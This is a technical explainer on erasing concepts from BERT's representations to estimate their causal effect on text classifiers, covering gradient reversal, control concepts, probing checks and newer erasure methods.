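These losses can be severe for one concept but slight for the representation as a whole. A bound in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) implies that removing a balanced two-valued concept must lose at least one bit of the original information. One bit is very little for the vectors of a long article, but the control in the example loses 0.8 of its single bit. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) state in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that the conflict also applies to their newer method. In a simulation, they found that erasure did little damage when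 the removed concept and everything else were only weakly dependent, so keeping a control that is only slightly correlated with the treated concept should cause little loss.

The invented collection of 200 articles shows how the conflict affects an estimate. The adjectives and the politician go together in 180 of the articles, and the classifier's score depends only on the politician, with 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Suppose the analyst wants to estimate the effect of the adjectives, and the encoder forgets them completely.

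The representation can identify the politician as A or B in at most 40 articles, 10 from each combination of politician and adjectives, and must give the other 160 the same vector. The warm and cold groups then look alike, because each contains 10 articles recognisably about A, 10 recognisably about B and 80 that could be about either. If the labels match the classifier's scores on average, a new classifier will give the 160 articles a score of 0.5. Each of their scores then changes by 0.3, a TRITE of 0.6, so the estimated effect is 160 × 0.6 / 200 = 0.48, although the concept has no effect.

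Keeping all the information about the politician would have given the correct estimate, zero. But keeping a control concept that is correlated with the forgotten one can also make an estimate too low. This happened in the previous section, where the new classifier used the adjectives as a substitute for the politician.

### Removing only what the control does not explain

A weaker goal avoids the contradiction. Z can be independent of T given C, which means that among texts with the same value of C, the vectors do not help anyone predict T:

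P(T | Z, C) = P(T | C)

A representation can meet this condition and still keep all the information about the control. In the 90% example, anyone could still predict T from C with 90% accuracy, but could do no better. For the news articles, the vectors would show whether an article was about A or B, but among articles about A they would not show whether the adjectives were warm or cold. This suits the analyst's question, which is how much adjectives matter for a given politician.

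The published training objective does not enforce the weaker goal. It rewards the encoder when one small classifier predicts the control, C, well, and penalises it when another predicts the treated concept well. The second classifier receives the vectors but is not given the value of C separately. It can therefore reach 90% accuracy by inferring C from the vectors, and the encoder can reduce that accuracy only by degrading the information about C. Training ends in a compromise between fully preserving C and fully removing the treated concept, and the balance depends on the weight given to each task.

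Developers can enforce the weaker goal by changing the data they give the adversary (the classifier that tries to recover the treated concept). *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) suggests training it only on examples from a single class. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) instead gave it the class label as an extra input, by adding a layer with one part shared by all classes and a separate part for each class. Recovering the label from the vectors doesn't help an adversary that already has it, so training doesn't push the encoder to hide it. In CausaLM, developers could replace the class label with the control concept, since the analyst already has labels for both the treated and control concepts.

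The extra input modestly improved accuracy and fairness. Han and colleagues compared the fairest models that lost no more than about 5% of accuracy. On tweets, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.3% and a fairness score from 92.9 to 95.2. On short biographies, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 77.6% and fairness from 62.0 to 63.7. The standard version's accuracy on tweets had a standard deviation of about 10 points over five runs, so the gain there is uncertain.

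Conditional removal doesn't help when the control determines the treated concept, as in the second clinical graph. All patients with a given recommendation then have the same condition, so there is nothing to remove within each group. The encoder could stay unchanged, and the estimate would be close to zero however much the classifier relied on depression.

### Adding a second control topic

Feder and colleagues tested how sensitive their estimates were to the choice of controls by adding a second control topic, the one that ranked third in its association with film reviews. They trained the encoder to forget the film topic, first with one control and then with both, and each time estimated the film topic's effect on the sentiment classifier for film reviews. They did this on three versions of the data, which differ in how strongly the film topic is correlated with positive labels.

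| Version of the data | One control topic | Two control topics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.207 | 0.190 | −0.017 |
| Gentle | 0.260 | 0.247 | −0.013 |
| Aggressive | 0.605 | 0.607 | +0.002 |

They interpret the decreases as a sign that confounding had inflated the estimates made with one control. That is possible, but adding a control also gives the new classifier another substitute for the missing topic, which would lower the estimate even without confounding. Chance differences between training runs could also cause changes this large. In the balanced race experiment, the estimate differed from the true effect by 0.032, about twice the largest change here.

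The stability of the figures does not show that one control topic was enough. Two estimates can agree because they share the same error, and the true effect is unknown because there are no counterfactual texts for topics. The third-ranked topic may have had little to do with the film topic, and 47 others remained uncontrolled. The comparison also lacks a run with no control topic, which would have shown whether the first control made any difference.

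### Confounders that nobody listed

A classifier receives only the text, so the writer's political views can affect its output only through what they change in the text, such as the choice of quotations. In principle, every confounder of a concept's effect on a classifier is therefore somewhere in the text, but the analyst can protect only the concepts that someone has thought of and labelled. Feder and colleagues accept that their adjectives experiments may have had confounders beyond those they tested. Their checks can show that training preserved a named control, but training may also have removed concepts that nobody checked. They also point out that methods with no causal graph still depend on assumptions about how concepts are related, but leave those assumptions unstated.

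Continuing to train the encoder to predict hidden words gives unnamed concepts some protection, but less than naming them does. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) compares a recent removal method with and without labels for the information to be kept. With labels, the method removed information about race while preserving the sentiment of texts with minimal loss. Without them, the trade-off between removing race and preserving sentiment was more noticeable, because the method had to protect everything in the original vectors instead of prioritizing what the task needed.

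Adding as many controls as possible also carries risks. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) examines the bias that arises when an analyst estimates the effect of one property of a text but describes the rest incompletely. It evaluates that description by its fidelity (how much of the remaining language it captures) and by overlap (whether texts with and without the property are still comparable under that description). A fuller description improves fidelity but can reduce overlap. If it includes the politician, the events, the quotations and the newspaper, there may be no cold article that matches a given warm one. In CausaLM, each extra control likewise removes one source of confounding but leaves the second classifier more information from which to reconstruct the treated concept.

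## Training the representation to forget one concept and keep others

CausaLM compares two classifiers, which an analyst builds in three stages. The first is BERT's original pretraining, which the analyst gets by downloading the encoder. In the second, the analyst further trains a copy of the encoder on the classifier's training texts, with extra tasks for the treated and control concepts. In the third, the analyst trains a new head for each encoder on labelled examples of the real task.

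The second stage needs concept labels but no sentiment labels, so one altered encoder can serve several tasks on the same kind of text. Each new treated concept, however, needs its own encoder. Feder and colleagues point out that the method works for any classifier with a pretrained encoder, not only those built on BERT, because it changes the encoder before the classifier learns its task.

Developers often let the encoder's weights change in the third stage, because this tends to improve accuracy. In CausaLM, this could undo the second stage, because the text still contains the treated concept. If the concept helps to predict the labels, training on them could teach the encoder to represent it again. Feder and colleagues describe their classifiers as "differing by the representations they use as input", which suggests that they trained only the heads in the third stage.

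### The loss in the second stage

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how bad a set of predictions is. For a yes-or-no question, the loss on one text is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the head assigns to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.1 gives 2.303.

In the second stage, four small heads read the vectors of the same encoder, and each has its own loss. Equation 9 in the CausaLM paper combines the four, averaged over the training texts:

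L = L_word + L_next + L_control − λ × L_treated

The first two terms continue BERT's original training on hidden words and neighbouring sentences. The third is the loss for predicting the control concept, with one such term for each control if there are several. The fourth is the loss for predicting the treated concept. The number λ sets how much weight the encoder's training gives to forgetting the treated concept.

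| Term | What the head predicts | Effect of training the head | Effect of training the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_word | Hidden words | Lowers the loss | Lowers the loss |
| L_next | Whether one sentence follows another | Lowers the loss | Lowers the loss |
| L_control | The control concept | Lowers the loss | Lowers the loss |
| L_treated | The treated concept | Lowers the loss | Raises the loss |

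L_treated has a minus sign in the equation, so lowering it raises L. Training therefore minimises L over the weights of the encoder and the first three heads, and maximises L over the weights of the treated concept's head.

An ordinary training program can't do this by itself, because it lowers one loss over all the weights at once. If a developer gave it L, it would train the treated concept's head to answer wrongly. That would lower L by raising L_treated, but the encoder could still represent the concept as before.

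### One step of gradient reversal

Feder and colleagues solved this with the reversal layer from the 2015 work by Ganin and colleagues. The layer sits between the encoder and the treated concept's head, and vectors pass through it unchanged. After the head makes its prediction, the program works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. It then moves each weight against its gradient. The reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder, so the same update that improves the head's predictions makes the encoder's vectors less useful for predicting the concept.

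A network with two weights illustrates the arithmetic. The text is a single number, x = 1, which the encoder multiplies by a weight w = 1 to produce the representation z = wx = 1. The head, with weight v = 2, predicts that the concept is present with probability σ(vz), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The concept is present, so the correct answer is 1. The learning rate, which scales the size of each step, is 0.1, and λ is 1.

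The head's probability is σ(2) = 0.881, and its loss is 0.127. For this type of loss, the gradient with respect to vz is the probability minus the right answer, 0.881 − 1 = −0.119. The other gradients follow by multiplication:

Gradient for v = −0.119 × z = −0.119

Gradient for z = −0.119 × v = −0.238

Gradient for w without reversal = −0.238 × x = −0.238

Gradient for w with reversal = +0.238

The program subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from each weight.

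| | Before the step | After an ordinary step | After a reversed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder weight w | 1 | 1.0238 | 0.9762 |
| Head weight v | 2 | 2.0119 | 2.0119 |
| Probability of the concept | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.877 |

The head improves by the same amount in both cases. Changing only the head would have raised the probability to 0.882, but the encoder's reversed step more than cancels this gain because the encoder's gradient is twice as large as the head's. With λ = 0.25, the two changes would nearly cancel out.

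### Why fooling one head does not remove the concept

In this small network, the encoder has forgotten the concept only when w = 0, because every text then has the same representation. A second text, which lacks the concept and has x = −1, helps show what happens at other values of w. It produces the same gradients as the first, so averaging over both leaves the step above unchanged.

Suppose a developer stops training the head at v = 2 but continues to train the encoder. The weight w falls past zero, because lowering it keeps raising the frozen head's loss. At w = −1, the head gives the concept a probability of 0.119 in text that has it and 0.881 in text that lacks it. These predictions are wrong, with a loss of 2.127, but reversing them identifies the concept every time.

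The head therefore has to keep learning. At w = −1, its own training pushes v down, and once v is negative the head is right again. The reversed gradient then pushes w back up towards zero. Even so, the two weights may never settle. If η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the head gives to the wrong answer, one step with λ = 1 produces

w′ = w − ηgv

v′ = v + ηgw

Squaring both equations and adding them gives

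w′² + v′² = (w² + v²) × (1 + η²g²)

On a graph of w against v, the weights therefore spiral slowly outward around the point where both are zero. Starting from w = 1 and v = 2, the encoder's weight w passes zero after a little over 20 steps and reaches about −2.4 after about 40. The two texts are then further apart in the representation than they were at the start, but v is close to zero, so the head gives both texts a probability of about 0.5. Its loss is about 0.693, the same as if the encoder had forgotten the concept completely.

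A real encoder has millions of weights and is trained on several other tasks, and it might not cycle like this. But the example shows that the loss can be at the level of guessing because the head has not yet adapted to the encoder's latest changes.

Gradient reversal has another weakness, according to *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which describes a defence against prompts that get around a language model's safety training. When a representation makes the answer obvious, the classifier's loss and gradients are small, so the encoder changes least when the concept is easiest to predict from its representation. In the two-weight network, increasing v from 2 to 6 raises the head's probability for the right answer to 99.8% and shrinks the encoder's step from 0.024 to 0.0015. The paper reports better results from training the classifier for a while, then the main network,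 and continuing to alternate. It offers the small gradients only as a possible explanation.

A head can also fail because it is the wrong kind of classifier for the pattern that remains, so Simai and colleagues tested their altered representations with several kinds. On one data set, a four-layer network recovered the removed concept with 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbor classifier reached 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for always choosing the more common answer.

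### What complete success would guarantee

If the head could learn any rule and always found the best one, its average loss would be H(T | Z), the uncertainty about the treated concept T that remains once the representation Z is known. This loss can't be larger than H(T), the uncertainty without Z, and the two are equal only if Z and T are independent. If the encoder raised the best head's loss to H(T), no classifier could use Z to predict the concept better than by guessing. For a concept present in half of the texts, H(T) is 0.693 in natural logarithms.

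This guarantee of independence applies to the collection as a whole and is weaker than what the analyst needs. It does not ensure that the altered encoder gives the same result for an article and its counterfactual version.

For example, a collection might contain 50 articles for each combination of politician A or B and warm or cold adjectives. An encoder could output 1 for warm articles about A and cold articles about B, and 0 for the rest. Half of the warm articles and half of the cold ones would get a 1, so nobody could infer the adjectives from the output. But switching any one article's adjectives from warm to cold, or from cold to warm, would change its output.

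A control task for the politician would prevent this failure. The representation would then have to encode the politician, and anyone who knew the politician and the output could work out the tone. The same pattern could still arise with another concept that has no control task. The case is artificial, and nothing suggests that BERT's training tends to produce it, but it shows that a concept can affect the vectors even when it can't be predicted from them.

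### What λ = 1 rewards

The encoder is also trained on the other three tasks, and these can outweigh the objective of forgetting the concept. The conflict is greatest for adjectives, because an encoder that helps to predict the hidden word "lovely" also provides evidence that the word is an adjective.

Let W be a hidden word, and let T be whether it is an adjective. Someone who knows the word nearly always knows T as well, so the uncertainty about the word splits into two parts:

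H(W | Z) = H(T | Z) + H(W | Z, T)

With ideal heads, L_word equals the left-hand side and L_treated equals H(T | Z). If both tasks use the same hidden words, then

L_word − λ × L_treated = H(W | Z, T) + (1 − λ) × H(T | Z)

At λ = 1, the last term disappears. Hiding whether the word is an adjective raises L_treated, but it raises L_word by the same amount, so the total does not change. Forgetting lowers the total only when λ is greater than 1.

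A control concept that is correlated with the treated one makes forgetting even less worthwhile. With the earlier figures for 90% agreement, keeping the control leaves 0.53 bits about the treated concept, while fully removing the treated concept loses at least 0.8 bits about the control. Keeping the control therefore gives the lower total loss at λ = 1, and full removal becomes better only when λ is above about 1.5.

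Real heads are not ideal, and a small head may miss information that an ideal one would use. The encoder can then raise that head's loss with little harm to the other tasks. The calculation shows what lowers the overall loss at λ = 1, but training may give a different result.

### Building the tasks

Feder and colleagues had to turn each concept into a prediction task for a small head. For adjectives, they hid some of the words in a review, and the head predicted whether each hidden word was an adjective. Most words in a review are not adjectives, so a head could be right most of the time by always predicting "no". To prevent this, they hid equal numbers of adjectives and other words, so that guessing would be right only half of the time.

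The forgetting task differs from the analyst's question because it concerns only hidden words, whereas the encoder reads the whole review in the third stage. The task therefore never directly penalises the encoder for representing a visible adjective. Some of the forgetting may carry over because the encoder uses the same weights for hidden and visible words, but the loss does not require it.

The task is also only to predict whether a word is an adjective, while a sentiment classifier depends on which adjective it is. An encoder could in principle stop representing "excellent" and "dreadful" as adjectives and still represent one as praise and the other as criticism. The published estimates for adjectives came close to the true effects, so the training probably removed some of this sentiment information too, although close estimates alone can't prove it.

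For topics, the label records whether a topic's share of the review is above the median, so the two labels are equally common. The topic model supplies the labels without human work, but they split a continuous quantity at a single point. If the median share is 0.10, reviews with shares of 0.09 and 0.11 get different labels, while reviews with shares of 0.11 and 0.90 get the same one. An encoder that hides which half a review belongs to could still reveal how far the topic's share is from the median.

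The gender task is to predict the gender of the person a sentence describes, and the race task is to predict the person's race, each with two possible answers. Feder and colleagues generated the sentences themselves, so they knew the right answers from the names they had chosen. Someone studying real articles would need people to label them or a second program to guess the labels. With guessed labels, the encoder would learn to forget the program's guesses, including its mistakes.

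The gender task becomes harder to interpret when gender is correlated with emotion. In the most strongly correlated version, 90% of the joyful sentences have a female name, compared with 10% of the rest. A head can then predict gender with 90% accuracy and a loss of 0.325 using only whether a sentence is joyful. To reduce the head to chance accuracy, the encoder would have to damage its representation of joy, which the final classifier needs for its own task.

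In the intermediate version, 90% of joyful sentences have a female name, and sentences with other emotions are evenly split between female and male names. Joy strongly predicts gender, but a head can infer much less about gender from the other emotions. The encoder can therefore hide gender while losing less information about emotion than in the most strongly correlated version.

### Settings and training curves

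Feder and colleagues used BERT-base, the smaller of the two BERT models Google first released, and let the second stage change all 12 of its layers. They trained for five epochs (passes through the texts) with λ = 1. They did not tune these settings.

Nobody adjusted λ to make the estimates match the known effects, which makes the results more credible in one respect. But the lack of tuning also means the experiments don't show how much the estimates depend on λ. An analyst with a new collection can't tune λ against the true effect because it is unknown, but could repeat the second stage with several values of λ and see whether the estimate changes. If the estimate keeps rising with λ, the encoder may not have fully forgotten the concept at the lower values, or the stronger training may be damaging other information.

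Feder and colleagues also plotted how the losses changed during the second stage. The loss for the treated concept converged after one or two epochs, so five epochs were probably enough for that part of the training to run its course. A flat curve does not prove that the encoder has forgotten the concept, however, and the level at which it flattens matters. For a concept present in half of the texts, the levels have these meanings:

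| Loss for the treated concept | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Well below 0.693 | The head can still predict the concept. |
| About 0.693 | The encoder has forgotten the concept, or this head can't find it. |
| Well above 0.693 | The head is confidently wrong, so the vectors may still reveal the concept. |

The level for guessing is lower when the concept is present in more or fewer than half of the texts; at 30%, for example, it is 0.611. To distinguish between the two explanations in the middle row, the analyst has to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier to detect the concept.

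Feder and colleagues write that race was the control concept for gender, but their plot of the gender losses shows training without a control task. It is therefore unclear whether the published estimates for gender came from an encoder that was also trained to keep race.

Leaving out the control task would have caused little confounding in the balanced version of the sentences, but an experiment without a control task can't show that control tasks help. Leaving it out would also weaken one of Feder and colleagues' explanations. They compared CausaLM with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes a concept by repeatedly deleting the directions in the vectors that predict it. INLP's estimates for gender were far too high, and they suggested this was because INLP does not preserve control concepts. If their own gender encoder had no control task either, the difference between the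 two methods must have another cause.

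## Checking what was forgotten and what was kept

An analyst who studies real articles usually has no counterfactual texts, so they can't directly check whether an effect estimate is right. They can still examine the encoder behind the estimate, using only the concept labels from the second stage. The basic tool is a probe, a new classifier trained to predict a concept from an encoder's vectors. The encoder's weights stay frozen while the probe trains, so the encoder can't adapt to the probe as it could to the adversary during gradient reversal.

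A full check requires running a probe for the treated concept, and one for each control concept, on three representations: the original, the plainly fine-tuned and the counterfactual. The treated concept should be easy to predict from the first two and hard to predict from the third, while the controls should stay easy to predict from all three. If the plainly fine-tuned encoder has also lost a concept, the loss comes from the further training on those texts rather than from the forgetting task.

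### The original probes

Feder and colleagues ran these probes for all four treated concepts. Accuracy was high with the original and the plainly fine-tuned representations, and almost 100% for some concepts. With the counterfactual representation, it fell to slightly above chance for gender and adjectives, but the drop was less clear for race and topics. Accuracy on the control concepts was 2 to 10 percentage points lower with the counterfactual representation than with the original. Feder and colleagues call the probes a sanity check, because a probe measures what one classifier can extract from the vectors and may miss other information in them.

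Each result is an average over the three versions of the data, which could hide a sizeable leak. In the most strongly correlated version of the gender data, knowing whether a sentence is joyful is enough to predict gender with 90% accuracy. A mood classifier trained on this version with the counterfactual representation later reached 97.1% accuracy on balanced sentences, so the representation must still have contained information about which sentences were joyful. A classifier that recognises joy that reliably could predict gender in this version with about 88% accuracy. If the four moods were equally common, always guessing the more common gender would give 70%. A gap of 18 points in this version and none in the other two would put the average only 6 points above chance.

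The loss on hidden words is another check for damage. Feder and colleagues found that it was lower for the counterfactual encoder than for the plainly fine-tuned one in the adjectives and topics experiments, and slightly higher in the gender experiment. They conclude that the representation remained informative. For adjectives, however, the low loss is ambiguous, because the forgetting task should make hidden words harder to guess. Either the encoder kept some knowledge of which words were adjectives, or it improved in other ways, or the two training runs hid different words, which makes their losses hard to compare.

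### When a new classifier recovers the concept

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that an adversary's failure can be misleading. They trained small recurrent networks to classify tweets, either by sentiment or by whether the tweet mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary, connected through a gradient reversal layer, to predict the race, gender or age of the tweet's author from the vectors used for classification. Half of the tweets belonged to each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training, they froze the encoder and trained an "attacker", a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets.

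| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case. The test sets contained about 10,000 tweets, so chance would rarely change an accuracy by more than a percentage point. On new tweets that neither network had seen, the attacker did even better, predicting race from the sentiment encoder with 59.7% accuracy. Overfitting does not explain the gap either, because attackers trained on 90% of the encoder's own training tweets still reached 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy on the remaining 10%.

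Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8% in the sentiment task, but raising λ to 3 increased it to 60.2%. At λ = 5 the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task at all. In one run with λ = 2, the attacker predicted gender with 42.8% accuracy, which is as much of a leak as 57.2% because reversing every prediction would give that accuracy.

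A probe accuracy of 56% could mean that all the texts reveal the concept slightly, or that 12% reveal it completely and the rest reveal nothing (0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56). Elazar and Goldberg found signs of such concentration. They repeated the race experiment with ten random seeds and found 776 of the 10,000 tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers got right. Random guessing would have produced about 107. These tweets tended to contain rare words, which may have appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide what they reveal. TRITE may therefore be badly wrong for a few texts even when the average probe result looks good.

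These accuracies do not carry over directly to CausaLM, which uses a different encoder and trains it to forget the concept before it learns the main task. But CausaLM's forgetting task also relies on gradient reversal, so newly trained probes are an important check on whether the concept was forgotten. The paper does not try several kinds of probe to see whether a stronger one would recover more.

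### Probes that rely on another concept

A successful probe can also mislead. The simplest reason is that it can predict the treated concept from a control correlated with it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) addresses this by fitting a separate, balanced probe within each class of the main task. The equivalent in CausaLM would be to fit one within each group of texts that have the same value of the control. If probing succeeds on all the texts together but fails within every group, the overall probe was probably using the control.

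Probes can also pick up the wrong information when they have no need of it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for linear classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example. A small case shows how. Suppose each text's vector has two numbers, the first expressing gender and the second profession, and the collection has four texts:

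(1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1), (−3, 1)

The sign of the first number always identifies the gender, so a probe could ignore the second number and have a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers also classifies every text correctly, and its margin is √2, or about 1.41. Training for the largest margin therefore produces a probe that gives profession as much weight as gender.

Now suppose a removal method deletes the direction that this probe uses. The four vectors become

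(0, 0), (0, 0), (2, −2), (−2, 2)

The deletion was supposed to remove only gender, but it also removed profession from the representations of the first two texts. In the other two, the sign of the first number still reveals gender.

For adversarial removal, Kumar and colleagues proved that, under similar assumptions, the adversary can be just as accurate with an encoder that still depends on the concept as with one that has dropped it. The encoder that keeps the concept can even have a better training loss, so training may produce that encoder instead.

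Kumar and colleagues then tested ordinary networks on three real data sets. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the unwanted concept. The other two were to classify tweets, with gender or race as the unwanted concept. Adversarial training made the contradiction classifier less dependent on negation, but far from independent of it. It did not significantly reduce the tweet classifiers' dependence on gender or race. In the contradiction task, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level expected from the correlation between concept and label alone. They point out that successful removal would produce this result, but unsuccessful removal could too.

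Their most useful test starts with a "clean" classifier, one trained only on texts that share a single value of the concept. It could not have learned a link between the concept and the label, so removing the concept should change nothing. But INLP reduced a clean contradiction classifier to guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero, and adversarial training made a clean classifier start to use the concept.

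An analyst could adapt this test to CausaLM by training both heads only on sentences about women, for example, and then estimating the effect of gender as usual. The estimate should be close to the noise floor. A much larger value would mean the forgetting task had changed something else. The test is imperfect because the original encoder may already mix gender with other information, so a head could respond to gender without having learned any link between gender and the labels.

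### Removal methods since 2025

There are newer methods than the adversaries of 2018 and 2020, but removing a concept completely is still difficult. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), preventing nonlinear classifiers from recovering a concept is "largely an open problem", and nonlinear removal methods may damage unrelated information. Removing only what a linear classifier can use is easier. LEACE (2023) does this with a formula, after which linear classifiers provably can't predict the concept better than a constant guess, though a network with a hidden layer may still recover it.

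Weakening a concept does not remove it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that if an edit shrinks some components of a vector without deleting them, a newly fitted linear classifier can compensate with larger weights. This is another reason to train a new probe instead of reusing an old one.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* used several nonlinear classifiers to test whether the concept could still be predicted from BERT representations after erasure, and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. The earlier methods it tested included one that fine-tunes the encoder adversarially, as CausaLM does. With the best of these earlier methods, accuracy on the three data sets was still 12 to 14 points above chance for fine-tuned encoders and 8 to 12 points above for frozen ones. The paper's method brought every tested classifier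 down to about chance. It gradually reduces a measure of statistical dependence that covers nonlinear patterns, so it doesn't rely on defeating one particular adversary.

How much task accuracy is lost when a concept is removed depends on the encoder and the data. When the Obliviator method removed gender from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model's vectors for short biographies, accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only mildly. It fell more with BERT's vectors. The loss grew when the experimenters made the concept and the task labels more strongly correlated. Removal may therefore do less damage with a newer encoder than with BERT, but it is still difficult when the data are strongly biased.

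Simai and colleagues prove that removal erases the concept completely and loses no other information if the new vectors are independent of the concept and a decoder can rebuild the original vector exactly from the new vector and the concept label. They do not prove that training will meet these conditions. The results since 2025 make nearly complete removal more plausible, but they also raise the standard of evidence. Analysts used to accept one failed probe as proof of forgetting, but they should now expect to run several and report the strongest.

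### Removing too much

Every probe for the treated concept can fail because the encoder has destroyed the useful information in its vectors along with the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives the extreme case of random output, which contains no information about the concept or anything else. In the paper's controlled tests, existing methods either left in a good deal of information about the concept or lost all the useful information.

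Probes for the control concepts can detect such damage only in concepts the analyst has named. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) devised a more general control. They used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at identifying the word at each position. Then they removed the same number of random directions. If random removal does as much harm, the drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to the loss of the property.

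This control matters because INLP can remove most of the directions in a model's vectors. It deleted 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors to eliminate the grammatical relations between words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and compared INLP with two methods that remove less. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1%. Each cell below gives its accuracy after removing the property, then after random removal.

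| Property removed | INLP, 2020 | INLP, 2025 | LEACE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 7.1% / 12.3% | 8.7% / 4.7% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 12.3% / 56.5% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 61.9% / 89.7% | 73.0% / 90.2% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In the 2025 run of INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Targeted removal of grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy by 85 points with INLP, but by only 7 with LEACE and 15 with mean projection, two methods that change the representations less. Most of the 85-point drop must have come from collateral damage, which cannot be seen from the targeted figures alone. The drops of 7 and 15 points may be too low, because both methods can leave nonlinear traces of the property.

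Elazar and colleagues also restored the removed information by attaching the correct label for the property to each altered vector and retraining the last layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had removed other useful information too. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' 2025 experiment, accuracy recovered to 87.1% after INLP and to 96.6% after LEACE. Accuracy can exceed the original 94.1% because the correct labels add information that BERT did not have.

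Both controls need some adaptation for CausaLM. An analyst can attach the treated concept's label to the counterfactual vectors, retrain the head, and check whether the predictions return to those of the original classifier. Random removal has no exact equivalent, because adversarial training changes all the encoder's weights instead of deleting a set number of directions. Training an encoder to forget shuffled labels comes close, but it is a weak test because a head that can't learn its labels has little consistent effect on the encoder. A stricter test is to forget a real concept that should be unrelated to the task, such as whether a review mentions a weekday, and to adjust λ until the vectors move about as far from the originals as they did for the treated concept.

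The decoder used by Simai and colleagues suggests a further check that needs no list of controls. The analyst trains a network to rebuild each original vector from the counterfactual vector and the treated concept's label. Large errors on new texts would suggest that information was lost, though they would not show whether the classifier uses that information. If damage appears, one option is the restriction proposed in *MANCE* (2026), which limits each edit so that the vectors stay among those the model naturally produces. The paper reports that adding this restriction to earlier methods makes their edits more precise.

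### Which way each fault pushes the estimate

If the encoder has not fully forgotten the concept, the new head can still use what remains, so the predictions change too little and the estimate is usually too low. If the encoder has lost other information that the original classifier relied on, the predictions usually change too much and the estimate is too high.

Both rules have exceptions, because the estimate measures the size of the combined change. Suppose removing the concept should lower the probability of "positive" by 0.20 for one review. With two classes, the correct TRITE is 0.40. The table is based on the assumption that the separate changes add up.

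| What the encoder loses | Change in the probability of "positive" | TRITE |
|---|---|---|
| The whole concept and nothing else | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Half of the concept | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| The whole concept and some favourable evidence worth 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| The whole concept and some unfavourable evidence worth 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Half of the concept and some favourable evidence worth 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

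In the fourth row, removing too much makes the estimate too low. In the last row, two faults cancel, so the estimate is exactly right even though probes would detect both. If the encoder has both kinds of fault, or if we don't know which way the lost information pushed the predictions, we can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. A new head that uses substitutes for the missing concept also lowers the estimate.

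A leak or a loss may have no effect, since a classifier need not use everything in its vectors. Elazar and colleagues trained a probe that predicted whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information did not make BERT any worse at identifying words. Across their six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the harm done by removal was only 0.085. A leak matters most if the kind of head that makes the final predictions can use it, so at least one probe should have the same design as that head.

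### Training on biased data and testing on balanced data

Feder and colleagues also tested whether forgetting a concept protects a classifier from a bias in its training data. They trained classifiers on the most strongly correlated version of each data set and tested them on the balanced version, where relying on the concept no longer helps.

| Treated concept | Original representation | Plainly fine-tuned representation | Counterfactual representation |
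|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.793 |
| Topics | 0.584 | 0.564 | 0.742 |
| Gender | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.971 |
| Race | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.970 |

The counterfactual representation gave the highest accuracy every time. For gender, the error rate fell from 7.6% to 2.9%. Plain fine-tuning on the same texts slightly reduced accuracy, so exposure to the texts alone does not explain the gains. The result is also useful to developers who want a less biased classifier and have labels for the concept.

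Improved accuracy is much weaker evidence about the effect estimates, because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability. Suppose the original classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.60 because of the author's gender. An encoder that forgets a little of the concept might lower this to 0.45, and one that forgets all of it might lower it to 0.20. Both corrections improve accuracy equally, but TRITE is 0.30 for the first encoder and 0.80 for the second. An encoder could also improve accuracy by losing a different misleading concept, which would introduce error into the estimate.

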